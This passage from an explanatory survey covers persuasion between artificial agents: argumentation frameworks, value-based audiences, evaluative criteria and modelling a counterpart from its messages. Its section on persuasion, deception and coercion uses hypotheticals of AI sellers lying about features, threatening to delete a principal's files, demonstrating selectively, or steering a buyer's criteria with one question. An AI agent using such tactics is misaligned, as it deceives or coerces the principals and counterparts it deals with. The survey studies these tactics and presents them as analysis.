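# Persuasion and manipulation in argumentation between artificial agents

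## How artificial agents argue with each other

Persuasion between artificial agents occurs when one computer program changes what another believes or chooses by giving it reasons. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1990s, at first for programs meant to trade, bargain and divide tasks with little human supervision. Their work draws on the study of negotiation and on argumentation theory, the study of how reasons support or undermine conclusions. More recently, they have also studied agents built on large language models (LLMs), which argue in ordinary prose.

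An agent can win another agent's agreement in two ways. Suppose one program is selling drawing software, and the buyer's program objects that the software looks hard to learn. The seller can answer the objection, for instance by showing that a beginner finishes a drawing in a few minutes. Or it can leave the objection unanswered, work out that the buyer gives most weight to price, and talk about price. The second way depends on an estimate of the other agent's criteria.

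### Agents and principals

An artificial agent is a program that receives messages and other observations, keeps some record of the state of the world, and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Saying that an agent "believes" a statement is shorthand for saying that it stores the statement, often with a probability, and acts on it. In an exchange, the persuader is the agent that tries to change what another agent believes or chooses, and the counterpart is that other agent, which may well be arguing back.

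*Information-Based Argumentation*, by Sierra and Debenham, describes a typical software trader of the 2000s. The agent has needs, plans and strategies, which its designers write in a probabilistic logic over a fixed vocabulary of concepts. It communicates through a short list of message types, such as asking for an item's features or how to make the item perform some task. An LLM agent instead uses a language model to produce both its reasoning and its messages, and it can say anything that can be said in English. *Inter-Agent Influence*, by Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), places LLM agents in ordinary work situations. In one, two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their respective users, so each agent has its own principal. In another, two research agents work for a single principal and share a forum.

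Two agents that knew everything relevant and wanted the same outcome would have little to argue about, because either could compute the best plan and send it to the other. Argument becomes useful when agents lack relevant information or want different outcomes. Parsons, Sierra and Jennings proposed argument-based negotiation as a way for agents to resolve conflicting objectives and correct mistakes in what each knows about the other's view of the world. Exchanging offers alone is a poor way to correct mistakes, because an agent whose offer is refused learns that the deal was not good enough but has to guess why.

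*Dialogue games that agents play within a society* (Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an agent called Andy, who owes a thesis to his supervisor, Ben, and some software integration to a project manager, Cindy. Andy does not know that Cindy has become the manager, or that the university will pay a large penalty if the integration is late, so he works on the thesis. Cindy could offer him more and more for his time, but it would be cheaper to tell him the two facts he lacks.

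The same researchers simulated agents dividing up tasks, and compared agents with and without the ability to argue. Arguing helped when knowledge was imperfect, and it was more efficient early in an encounter than late. The advantage was smaller when the agents had more resources. These gains are for the society of agents as a whole, so they don't show whether each listener benefited.

### Persuasion, negotiation and inquiry

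People exchange reasons for different purposes, and a move that is fair in one kind of conversation can be unfair in another. In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types by how they start and what they are for. Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* describes the three types that matter here as follows.

| Type of dialogue | Starting situation | Each participant's goal | Goal of the dialogue |
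|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | Persuade the other party | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests | Get what one most wants | A settlement both can live with |
| Inquiry | Need for proof | Find and verify evidence | Prove or disprove a hypothesis |

Inquiry is cooperative. In its strictest form, participants cannot retract a statement once they have accepted it, so they set a high standard of proof for accepting one. Persuasion is adversarial, and participants may take back what they have conceded. According to Walton, a participant in a persuasion dialogue presents only the information that helps prove her own thesis or disprove her opponent's. In negotiation, the truth of a statement matters less than whether the bargain is reasonable.

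On Walton's definition, one party rationally persuades another of a claim when four conditions hold: the other party does not yet accept the claim, the persuader presents an argument for it, the other party accepts every premise of that argument, and the argument is valid by criteria that both sides fixed at the start. Because of the third condition, an argument can work only if the other party accepts its premises or can be brought to accept them, so even a scrupulous persuader needs some idea of what the other party already accepts.

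What an agent accepts in a dialogue may differ from what it believes. In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, a review of formal systems for such dialogues, Prakken treats commitments as publicly declared points of view and assumes no link between them and the agent's internal beliefs. An agent can concede a point and still act as if it were false.

A sale between two agents mixes persuasion with negotiation. Sierra and Debenham consider a seller and a buyer of goods such as cameras, sewing machines and computer software. In an offer, the seller commits to supplying an item and the buyer commits to paying a certain amount. They negotiate over the price, where their interests conflict. But the buyer also has a private need, and has to decide whether the item meets it. A buyer of graphics software, for example, might ask to see how to draw a polygon with a red outline two pixels wide and fill it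 in blue. Whether the software does this well is a matter of opinion, and once the two sides disagree about it, they are in a persuasion dialogue. Prakken notes more generally that negotiators may disagree about why a proposal is in someone's interest. In Walton's example, a contractor and a homeowner are haggling over the price of a basement when the contractor has to convince the homeowner that the building code requires walls of a certain thickness.

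In Sierra and Debenham's software sale, the buyer can check what the seller says about price by looking up market prices. But it has no product reviews, so only the seller, which gains from the sale, can tell it what the software can do.

### Attack and refutation

A program that takes part in such exchanges needs an exact rule for which arguments stand at the end. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied one by discarding nearly all the detail. It helps to picture an argument as a claim together with the reasons for it, but in Dung's theory an argument is a bare item with no inner structure. An attack is a relation between two arguments: if one attacks the other, accepting the first counts against accepting the second. An abstract argumentation framework is a pair

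AF = (AR, *attacks*),

where AR is a set of arguments and *attacks* is the set of ordered pairs recording which argument attacks which.

An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments S if S contains a counterattack against every argument that attacks it. S is admissible if its members don't attack each other and are all acceptable with respect to S.

A cautious reasoner should first accept the arguments that nothing attacks, then add every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeat this second step until there are no new arguments to add. If F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, this procedure computes F(∅), then F(F(∅)), and so on. The result is called the grounded extension, or simply the accepted set.

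In Dung's example, two people, I and A, whose countries are at war, argue about who is blocking peace talks.

- i₁ (from I): your government is blocking the talks, because it does not recognise mine.
- a (from A): your government does not recognise mine either.
- i₂ (from I): your government is a terrorist government.

Here i₁ and a attack each other, since each blames the other side. The third argument, i₂, justifies withholding recognition, so it attacks a, and nothing attacks i₂.

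In the first round, only i₂ is accepted, because it alone has no attackers, so F(∅) = {i₂}. In the second round, i₁ is also accepted, because i₂ attacks its only attacker, a. This gives F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}. A third round changes nothing, because no argument defends a against i₂. The accepted set is {i₁, i₂}, and I has won.

If the exchange had stopped one move earlier, with i₁ and a attacking each other, the accepted set would have been empty. A bolder reasoner could still have accepted either i₁ or a by choosing a preferred extension, which Dung defines as an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The shorter exchange has two preferred extensions, {i₁} and {a}. Adding i₂ leaves only one, {i₁, i₂}, so the cautious and bold reasoners now accept the same arguments.

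This is a rather weak victory, because nothing in the procedure checks whether i₂ is true. If A had replied that the charge of terrorism was false, and I had no answer, A's reply would be the only accepted argument and the original dispute would be deadlocked again. Dung presents the theory as an account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and the example fits it. An anniversary editorial, which adds "25 years later" to Dung's title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, also distinguishes acceptance from belief. Its example is that a person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it.

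To refute an argument is to show that it is false, irrelevant or badly reasoned. In Dung's terms, an agent refutes an argument by attacking it with another argument that ends up in the accepted set. In the quarrel, i₂ refutes a. Before i₂ was introduced, i₁ attacked a but did not refute it.

Prakken uses a conversation about a car to show two ways to attack an argument. Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that it is not safe, since newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Her argument is a rebuttal, because it supports the opposite conclusion. Paul agrees that the newspapers reported this but says that they are unreliable on technical matters. His reply is an undercutter, because it denies that Olga's premise supports her conclusion. Olga then points out that the car's top speed is very high, and Paul concedes.

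The converse of attack is support. One argument supports another when accepting the first counts in favour of accepting the second. The seller of drawing software relies on support when it leaves an objection unanswered and talks about price instead. Sierra and Debenham reject attack as a tool for agents that cannot see each other's private circumstances, and build their whole method on supporting moves like the seller's.

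### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith and colleagues distinguish three of the ways a persuader can change a decision, based on how each affects the target's decision-making. The software sale can illustrate all three. Suppose the buyer's program scores buying at 5 and walking away at 6 (the numbers are invented), so without persuasion it will walk away.

One agent persuades another by supplying information, arguments or framings that the target uses in its own reasoning, until the target prefers the requested action. For example, a seller demonstrates that drawing a polygon with a red outline takes four steps. The buyer's principal draws such figures every day, so the buyer raises its score for buying to 7.

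Deception works by causing a false belief. The seller says the software opens all of the principal's old files, but it opens none. As before, the score for buying rises to 7, but this time it would drop back to 5 if the buyer learned the truth.

Coercion works by threatening or inflicting harm. Suppose the seller also stores the principal's existing drawings and threatens to delete them unless the buyer signs today. The buyer's opinion of the software hasn't changed, so buying still scores 5, but walking away now scores 2. Although a program may be unable to suffer, Smith and colleagues point out that a threat can target the tasks an agent has to complete and the tools it depends on.

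These categories can overlap in real cases. If the seller has no power to delete anything, its threat is coercion that rests on a deception. The boundary of deception is also hard to draw. A seller might demonstrate only the tasks at which its software excels, and the buyer might conclude that the software does everything equally well. Under the definition above, this is deception if the sale depends on the buyer's false belief, even if every statement in the exchange is true. Smith and colleagues used a narrower test in their experiments, counting a claim as false only when it contradicted the documents of the scenario. Selective demonstration would pass that test, and Walton's persuasion dialogue also permits it.

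The fourth term, manipulation, is roughly influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that misuses the target's way of deciding, but philosophers disagree about what this misuse consists of. Smith and colleagues count both social pressure and rational argument as persuasion, so some of what they call persuasion might be manipulation on a stricter view.

The second way of winning agreement falls within this disputed area. *An Argumentation Agent Models Evaluative Criteria* (Debenham, 2009) describes a persuader that estimates its counterpart's evaluative criteria, which are the standards the counterpart uses to judge a proposal and the weight it gives each one. The persuader then works with those criteria instead of against them. A counterpart model consists of this estimate and the persuader's view of what the counterpart believes and how it is likely to respond. The persuader's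 messages should lead the counterpart to believe what the persuader takes to be in the counterpart's best interests, "although it may not be in fact".

How does a persuader model its counterpart from messages alone, and how does it use that model to choose its arguments? If it chooses them this way and leaves the counterpart's objections unanswered, is it manipulating the counterpart or only being considerate? What happens when the same two agents meet repeatedly? In *Agent-Based Negotiation in Uncertain Environments*, Debenham and Sierra give every argumentative exchange two goals, to satisfy an immediate need and to develop the relationship in a desired direction. It is far from obvious that the same argument always serves both.

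## Evaluative criteria: what a counterpart judges by

Sierra and Debenham treat a criterion as a predicate that an item may or may not satisfy. For example, easy-to-use(*v*) means that item *v* is easy to use. A buyer seldom knows for certain whether an item satisfies a predicate, so it spreads its confidence over a scale of grades, such as fantastic, acceptable, just OK and shocking. An agent's evaluative criteria are all the predicates that affect its decision, along with the weight it gives to each.

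Criteria are different from beliefs, goals, preferences and values, though one sale can involve all of them. The program buying drawing software, for example, believes that drawing a polygon takes four steps, and a demonstration could prove it wrong. Its goal is a state of affairs it wants to bring about, such as its principal finishing her diagrams by noon. Its preferences rank whole deals, such as one package at €80 above another at €60. Ease of use is one of the criteria it uses to rank them. Ease of use matters because of a value, saving the principal's time, which would matter just as much if she were hiring an assistant.

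Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, connect goals to values through a standard form of argument: in circumstances R, we should perform action A, to reach new circumstances S, which realise goal G, which promotes value V. For the buyer, the argument might be that the principal draws by hand (R), so it should buy the software (A), so that she has it tomorrow (S) and finishes by noon (G), which saves her time (V). They list seventeen questions that a critic can ask about it. Several concern facts, such as whether she really draws by hand. Others ask whether the action harms some other value, or rules out a different action that would promote one. Facts can establish that the software uses up the month's budget, but not how much that matters.

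Atkinson and Bench-Capon draw on the philosopher John Searle to explain why perfectly rational and well-informed agents can still disagree about what to do. Beliefs have to fit the world, and there is only one world to fit. In deciding what to do, however, people try to make the world fit their desires, which may differ. In one of their examples, Sarah cannot have both a holiday and a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can ignore the case for a new car and keep driving her old one. For Jeremy, who loves cars, the same case for a new car is reason enough to give up the holiday.

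### Attacks that fail for some audiences

In Dung's theory, an attack has the same force whoever is listening. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), changed this by attaching a value to each argument. His framework has five parts,

VAF = (AR, *attacks*, V, *val*, P),

where AR and *attacks* are the arguments and attacks of Dung's theory, V is a set of values, *val* assigns to each argument the one value it promotes, and P is the set of possible audiences. An audience is an ordering of the values. For a given audience, argument x defeats argument y if x attacks y and the audience does not rank y's value above x's.

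The arguments an audience should accept are those that Dung's procedure accepts once the attacks that fail for that audience are removed. If no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments that promote the same value, each complete ordering of values gives exactly one preferred extension, so cautious and bold reasoners with the same priorities accept the same arguments.

Bench-Capon applies this to a case that the legal theorists Coleman and Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin in an accident that he did not cause. Close to a coma, he runs to the home of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he right to take it, and does he owe her compensation?

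- A (life): Hal was right, because a person may use someone else's property to save their own life.
- B (property): it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights.
- C (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- D (life): Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. And if a poor Hal need not pay, neither need a rich one.

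D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A.

An audience that puts life first accepts D, because nothing attacks it. D's attack on C succeeds because life outranks property, so the audience rejects C. No successful attack on B remains, so the audience accepts B too. But B's attack on A fails, because A promotes the higher value. The audience therefore accepts {A, B, D} and concludes that Hal was right to take the insulin and owes nothing.

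An audience that puts property first also accepts D, but for this audience D's attack on C fails. C is therefore accepted and defeats B, so nothing threatens A. The accepted set is {A, C, D}, which means that Hal was right to take the insulin but must pay for it.

Bench-Capon calls A objectively acceptable, because every ordering of the values leads an agent to accept it, and B and C subjectively acceptable, because only some orderings do. A persuader that doesn't know its counterpart's priorities is safest using objectively acceptable arguments. Finding them can take a lot of work, since the number of orderings grows from two for two values to 120 for five. Bench-Capon expects a small number of values to be enough for most disputes.

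The two audiences agree about what happened and which arguments attack which. They know the same four arguments and work out the result correctly, yet they disagree about compensation. Repeating D would not help the life-first reasoner, because the property-first reasoner already accepts D and denies only that it overturns C. Under the definition of refutation that goes with Dung's theory, C would already be refuted because an accepted argument attacks it. When audiences rank values, the definition needs a further condition, that the audience does not rank the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

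Bench-Capon makes the same point about income tax in an earlier paper, *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*. One person wants to raise it for the sake of equality, and another opposes the increase because they think enterprise deserves its reward. The first person can accept this, but not at the expense of equality.

New arguments can still change an audience's mind, but only if they appeal to a value the audience ranks high enough. Suppose a persuader wants the life-first audience to insist on compensation. It might attack D by pointing out that the law punishes starving people who steal food. This argument appeals to property, which the audience ranks below life, so the audience can agree with it and still keep D.

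An argument about life is more likely to change the result. Someone might object that Hal endangered Carla, who needs insulin too. This objection, F, attacks A, and the natural reply is C, that Hal will make good what he took. But C promotes property, so for the life-first audience the reply fails, F defeats A, and Hal was wrong to take the insulin. For the property-first audience, C defeats F and Hal was right. Oddly, the audience that values life most condemns Hal for saving his own life.

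Facts can restore agreement. Bench-Capon has every audience rank fact above all values, arguing that to do otherwise is wishful thinking. If Carla had plenty of insulin, that fact defeats F for both audiences, and both again hold that Hal was right, though they still disagree about compensation. If nobody knows how much insulin she had, a critic who ranks life first can assume she had too little, and the persuader has to settle the fact before it can persuade that critic.

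An ordering of values is a crude model of how anyone judges because it doesn't represent amounts. For an audience that ranks life above property, an argument from a slight risk to life beats an argument from an enormous loss of property. Each argument also promotes only one value, a restriction that *Preference-based argumentation: Arguments supporting multiple values* removes. A buyer weighing a price against a set of features needs numerical criteria.

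### Deciding whether to sign

Debenham supplies such a model. The buyer asks how certain it is that a proposed contract, δ, is a good one to sign. What actually happens, δ′, may differ from what the contract promises. For each possible outcome the buyer estimates P(δ′ | δ), the probability that the contract turns out that way, and P(acc(δ′)), its confidence that this outcome would be acceptable given its need. Debenham leaves open how to combine the two. The simplest way is to take an average weighted by probability,

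P(sign) = Σ P(δ′ | δ) × P(acc(δ′)),

with the sum running over the possible outcomes. The buyer signs if the result exceeds a level of certainty, c, that it has chosen for itself.

Suppose the buyer expects the software to arrive on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. It is 0.9 confident that on-time delivery would be acceptable, but only 0.3 confident that late delivery would be. Then P(sign) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and a buyer with c = 0.7 signs. (All numbers in this section's buying examples are invented.) A more careful buyer could refuse any contract with a significant chance of catastrophe, such as the software erasing the principal's files, however high the average is.

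Acceptability has at least three components. One is the buyer's confidence that the outcome will satisfy its need, which it builds from private criteria such as ease of use and solid construction. Another is its confidence that the deal is fair by the standards of the open market. If the buyer thinks the software's market value is equally likely to be €60, €70, €80, €90 or €100, its confidence that €80 is a fair price is the probability that the value is at least €80, or 0.6. Sierra and Debenham note that this method works for sardines, which have plenty of market data, but wouldn't work for a Google bid to take over Microsoft.

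The remaining component is subjective worth, which covers whether the buyer can meet its obligations under the deal and anything that makes the item valuable to this buyer in particular. A camera, for example, is worth more to a buyer who already owns compatible memory cards.

There are two natural ways to combine the components. Debenham gives a rule for a highly cautious agent: acceptability is 1 if every component exceeds its own threshold, and 0 otherwise. Sierra and Debenham add a rule for an agent that lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another,

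P(acc) = satisfaction^w₁ × fairness^w₂ × worth^w₃,

where the exponents set the influence of each component.

The two rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same pair of deals. In the table below, every threshold is 0.6, and the exponents are 1 for satisfaction and ½ for each of the others. The seller is assumed to do exactly what it promises, so the decision depends only on acceptability, and both buyers sign if acceptability is above 0.5.

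| Deal | Satisfaction | Fairness | Worth | Cautious rule | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury package | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0 (refuse) | 0.67 (sign) |
| Plain package | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 (sign) | 0.42 (refuse) |

The cautious buyer refuses the luxury package only because of its price. It would still refuse if the seller raised satisfaction and worth to 1. To change the decision, the seller would have to cut the price or show that the package sells for more elsewhere.

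The buyer that multiplies its scores can be persuaded another way. If the seller of the plain package demonstrates a few more tasks and raises satisfaction from 0.65 to 0.80, the product of the scores rises to 0.52 and the buyer signs, even though its doubts about the price haven't changed. So a seller can persuade a buyer that trades one component against another without refuting its objection, but this fails with a buyer whose objection is that the deal misses a fixed minimum. Even with the buyer that trades components, once its confidence in the price is 0.25 or lower, the product cannot exceed 0.5 with these exponents, whatever the seller says about the features.

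Sierra and Debenham advise a persuader that knows nothing about its counterpart's combining rule to ignore the rule and concentrate on the three components. This default is understandable because they expect the rule to be hard to model. But the rule determines whether the persuader can succeed without answering an objection, and a persuader that ignores it may keep praising the luxury package to a buyer that praise cannot persuade.

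### Buyers who cannot rank the options

The discussion so far has assumed that the counterpart has fixed priorities, even if only it knows them. Sierra and Debenham doubt that buyers are usually like this. They imagine an intelligent person choosing among twenty to fifty cameras in a trusted shop. They argue that he could not rank the cameras with any certainty, or even describe his uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible rankings. They think he would still be unable to do so if he borrowed every camera for a day and had skilled users to advise him, because there are so many features, and relating combinations of them to anything he cares about takes so much subjective judgement.

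They accept that he may know what he wants on each issue taken separately, such as paying less or having a feature rather than going without it.

They offer no measurements for this, but a rough calculation shows how few pairs of cameras the buyer's separate preferences can rank. Those preferences rank one camera above another only when it is better on some issues and worse on none. Suppose that two cameras differ on *n* issues, and that a coin toss decides which is better on each. The chance that one of them wins on every issue is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is a half for two issues and 1 in 512 for ten. Fifty cameras make 1,225 pairs, so with ten issues the buyer could expect to rank only two or three pairs this way. Real features are less random than this, since good ones tend to come together and to cost more. Still, for most pairs the buyer will have to weigh one issue against another, such as zoom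 against price.

This makes it plausible that he can't rank all fifty cameras, but he doesn't need a complete ranking to buy one. If he insists on a waterproof model under €300, he may be left with three, and his criteria could be firm even though he has no idea how to order the other forty-seven. He might also have stable weights but be unable to do so much arithmetic in his head. The thought experiment in the shop doesn't distinguish this from the more interesting possibility that he has no weights until somebody asks. A better test would be to offer him the same few pairs of cameras on different days, with no new information and little arithmetic to do, and see whether he chose the same way each time.

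A software buyer can score fifty cameras at once if it knows how much weight to give each criterion. But those weights have to come from its principal, who may never have thought about them, so they can be just as unsettled as a human shopper's.

Bench-Capon's framework can also represent an undecided audience. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) defines an audience as a partial ordering of values, which may leave some pairs unranked. In the original example of four arguments about Hal, a judge might not have ranked life against property. An attack fails only when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so every attack succeeds for this judge. D defeats C, B survives, and B defeats A, so the judge concludes that Hal was wrong to take the insulin, although both decided audiences held that he was right. A persuader defending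 Hal could therefore win by getting the judge to rank either value above the other. This result depends on letting attacks succeed by default, and a real judge may well suspend judgement instead.

### Discovering criteria and shaping them

According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, the relevant order of values in a persuasion dialogue is that of the person being persuaded. The persuader often has to elicit this order before it can find arguments that will work. If no argument works under the present order, the persuader must first get the counterpart to accept a different one. Sierra and Debenham similarly want their agent to discover the counterpart's key criteria, influence how much weight the counterpart gives them, and introduce new criteria "when it is strategic to do so".

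Discovering a counterpart's criteria and changing them are separate steps when the criteria are settled, but they are harder to separate when the counterpart forms its criteria during the conversation. Suppose a buyer is judging two cameras on ease of use alone. The compact scores 0.9 and the rugged model 0.7, so the buyer prefers the compact. The seller asks, "Will you be using it near water?" The buyer has never considered this, so it consults its principal and adds waterproofing as a criterion with an exponent of ½. The compact scores 0.2 on waterproofing and the rugged model 0.9. The overall scores are now 0.9 × √0.2 = 0.40 for the compact and 0.7 × √0.9 = 0.66 for the rugged model, so the buyer prefers the rugged model.

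The seller has reversed the buyer's choice with one question, without asserting anything that anyone could refute. If the principal does take photographs from a canoe, the question helped the buyer notice something that already mattered. If she might go near water once a year, the seller has probably led the buyer to adopt a criterion that suits the seller's stock. The messages and the change in the buyer's scores are the same in both cases. Whether the seller's question is ethical depends on what counts as misusing the buyer's way of deciding.

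### The persuader's own criteria

A persuader also judges by criteria when it chooses what to say, because it seldom wants only agreement. In *Multi-Criteria Argument Selection In Persuasion Dialogues*, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2011) mention agents that want to keep the dialogue short, a secretive agent that wants to reveal as little as possible, and a malicious agent that picks the arguments its audience will take longest to process. Their main illustration is a teacher agent that wants to be both persuasive and friendly. For the teacher, being persuasive means promoting the audience's values and having an impact, and being friendly means attacking few of the audience's arguments and using premises the audience has already stated.

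They define a criterion as a function that takes the current state of the dialogue and returns an ordering of the available arguments. The ordering may be partial, because the persuader often lacks the information to compare two arguments. The designer doesn't have to supply numerical weights, only to state which criteria affect which others, in which direction, and, where the designer has a view, which matter more. The agent then constructs arguments about which argument to use, and Dung's theory determines which of these are acceptable.

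In the worked example, an agent must choose between arguments A and B (unrelated to those about Hal). It wants to be unaggressive and to say things the audience is likely to accept. A attacks a premise of something the audience has said, while B undercuts something the audience has said, as Paul undercut Olga's argument about airbags. The designer regards attacking a premise as more aggressive, so the agent has a reason to prefer B. Neither argument uses a premise taken from the audience, which is a reason to treat them as equal. The agent can't use the audience's values to decide, because it doesn't know which value the audience puts first. The designer has not said whether politeness or acceptability matters more, so the two reasons defeat each other, and the agent could defend either conclusion. It ends up with a weak preference for B.

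Van der Weide and colleagues admit that their method sometimes leaves arguments incomparable, and recommend a numerical method wherever the designer can supply the numbers without making them up. Knowing more about its audience would not necessarily make the choice easier for the agent in the example. If it learned that the audience cared most about the value that A promotes, it would have a new reason to use A, but it would still have its original reason to avoid A, and its designer has not specified which reason should take priority.

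## Modelling the counterpart

A persuader usually has to work out its counterpart's criteria from messages alone. Sierra and Debenham set out a procedure for doing this during a sale. It starts with what the buyer says it is looking for and revises its estimate of the buyer's criteria after each exchange.

### Reading criteria from requests

A buyer might open by asking for "a camera for every-day family use". Sierra and Debenham call this the object of the negotiation. For each kind of object, the seller stores a starting probability distribution over grades for each of several criteria. For the family camera, the criterion "ease of use for point-and-shoot" starts with a probability of 0.6 for "fantastic", 0.4 for "acceptable", and zero for "just OK" and "shocking". The seller can learn these starting values from earlier sales. Debenham adds that a seller that meets the same buyers repeatedly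 can keep separate values for each buyer.

The buyer's requests are also evidence of what the buyer prefers. Suppose a buyer who wants to photograph wildlife asks to see how the camera photographs a duck. The seller's stored concepts link ducks to water, so it infers, with some probability, that the buyer would prefer a waterproof model. If someone shopping for a different kind of camera later makes the same request, the seller draws the same inference, but the less the two kinds of camera have in common, the weaker the inference is.

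Passing remarks are harder to use. A car buyer says, "My grandmother could not climb into that." To find out which criterion this bears on, the seller compares the concepts in the remark, S₁, with the concepts in each criterion, S₂, and takes the average similarity over all pairs:

similarity(S₁, S₂) = Σ Sim(x, y) / (|S₁| × |S₂|).

If "grandmother" is close enough to "octogenarian", the remark counts against the car on the criterion "suitable for an octogenarian". Averaging over all pairs of words reduces the effect of a single relevant word in a long remark, and Sierra and Debenham concede that a deeper analysis of the text would be better. They expect the method to work best when both sides agree on the possible criteria in advance.

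The seller uses the buyer's offers to estimate the most the buyer would pay. It treats each proposal as a sign that the buyer would accept those terms, and each counter-offer as a sign that the buyer is reluctant to accept the seller's last terms. Neither sign is certain, so the seller attaches a probability to each and derives a distribution over the buyer's maximum price. This works if there are few issues and the seller knows which direction the buyer prefers on each.

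### Updating an estimate

Sierra and Debenham introduce their arithmetic with a buyer that wants to know how easy some software is to use. At first it has no idea, so it gives each of the four grades a probability of 0.25. It then watches the seller perform a task and judges that the software's ease of use is "acceptable" with probability 0.8. Separately, it gives the demonstration a weight of 0.9, its estimate of how much this task reveals about ease of use in general.

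The buyer first looks for a distribution that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.8 and otherwise differs as little as possible from what it believed before. If *p* is the old distribution and *r* the new one, the difference between them is the relative entropy,

Σ rⱼ log(rⱼ / pⱼ),

with the sum running over the grades. Making this as small as possible leaves the other grades in their old proportions. Here they were equal, so they share the remaining 0.2 equally and get 0.067 each.

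The buyer then mixes this result with its old belief, according to the weight:

- acceptable: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.745
- each other grade: 0.9 × 0.067 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.085

A second identical demonstration would raise the probability of "acceptable" only to about 0.79, and no number of them could raise it past 0.8. Bayes' rule would let the evidence accumulate towards certainty if the demonstrations were independent, but a seller that draws four polygons shows much the same thing each time. Sierra and Debenham call their mixing step "fairly crude", though they point out that the observations are unlikely to be independent.

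The seller uses the same procedure to revise its estimates of the buyer's criteria, but it needs to be careful about giving any grade a probability of zero. Such a grade stays at zero when the evidence concerns other grades. If the evidence favours that grade, every distribution that fits the evidence is infinitely far from the old one, so the calculation has no answer. For example, a seller that starts with the family-camera values above can't learn from an observation that its buyer would be content with "just OK".

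### Evidence that the agent throws away

The agent adopts the result of this calculation only if the new distribution is "more interesting" than the old one, meaning further from what the agent would expect if it had observed nothing. The measure of distance is again relative entropy. If the agent would consider all four grades equally likely with no observations, the first demonstration increases the distance from 0 to 0.78 bits, so the agent keeps the update.

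The rule is meant to stop weak evidence from making the agent less certain. In Sierra and Debenham's example, the agent's probabilities for four grades are (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), with 0.7 on "acceptable". It then receives evidence that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.25. The agent discards this evidence because 0.25 is the probability it would assign to each grade if it knew nothing.

But the rule considers only how sharp the resulting distribution is, and can reject quite strong evidence. The table below starts from the same belief and gives every new demonstration a weight of 0.9. (The demonstrations are invented.)

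| New evidence | Fantastic | Acceptable | Just OK | Shocking | Distance from ignorance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 bits | |
| "Acceptable", 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 bits | Discard |
| "Shocking", 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.56 bits | Discard |
| "Shocking", 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.89 bits | Keep |

In the third row, a demonstration that the agent considers highly relevant was probably shocking, but the agent still believes that the software is probably acceptable. Ten more such demonstrations would change nothing, because the agent would compare each one with the same belief and discard it too. With these numbers, a rating of "shocking" has no effect until its probability reaches about 0.66, when the agent's belief in "shocking" jumps from 0.10 to about 0.60.

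A persuader that models its counterpart in this way will be slow to notice a moderate mistake. Suppose it is fairly sure that the buyer cares most about ease of use, but the buyer drops several hints that price matters more. If each hint only makes the persuader less certain, it discards them all and keeps talking about ease of use. The rule also seems partly unnecessary, since the persuader could give a small weight to any observation it considers uninformative.

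When no evidence arrives, the seller's distributions for its buyers' criteria gradually drift back towards ignorance, or towards another resting distribution if the seller knows a suitable one. This partly corrects wrong estimates and removes zero probabilities, but correct estimates drift just as fast.

### When the counterpart's purpose shifts

A counterpart may also change its mind about what it wants. Sierra and Debenham call the counterpart's underlying reason for the dialogue its disposition. The seller represents this disposition by the full set of distributions, one per criterion, associated with the stated object of the negotiation. The more concentrated these distributions are, the more confident the seller is that it understands the buyer.

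The seller detects a shift when something surprises it. A buyer who has asked for a camera for family use might ask to see how to photograph a drop of water falling from a tap. The seller expects very different criteria from a family buyer who photographs water drops than from a family buyer in general. It therefore becomes less sure about all the buyer's key criteria and flattens their distributions. If it moved the estimate (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) halfway to equal probabilities, "acceptable" would fall from 0.7 to 0.475. The seller can then look for common ground on a broader basis. This step has to bypass the rule about interesting updates, which would reject any flattening.

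A buyer may make a surprising request even though its purpose hasn't changed. Sierra and Debenham note that books on bargaining advise negotiators to vary their stance, for example between friendly and tough, so that the other side cannot work out their private information. The request about water drops might be meant to mislead the seller. If so, the seller's old estimates are still right, and flattening them helps the buyer. Sierra and Debenham describe this problem but give no test for telling a bluff from a real change. An offer would probably be better evidence than a request, because a buyer that bluffs with an offer risks having the seller accept it.

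They also do not specify how surprising a message must be or how far the seller should flatten its estimates. They report no experiments, so their work does not show how accurately the method recovers a buyer's criteria.

### Learning from refusals

*Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (Black and Atkinson, 2011) uses a simpler model and proves results about it. Two agents want to agree on a joint action. Each has its own arguments for and against various actions, and ranks values privately, as in Bench-Capon's framework. Earlier systems had modelled an opponent's beliefs and goals, but Black and Atkinson knew of none that modelled its values.

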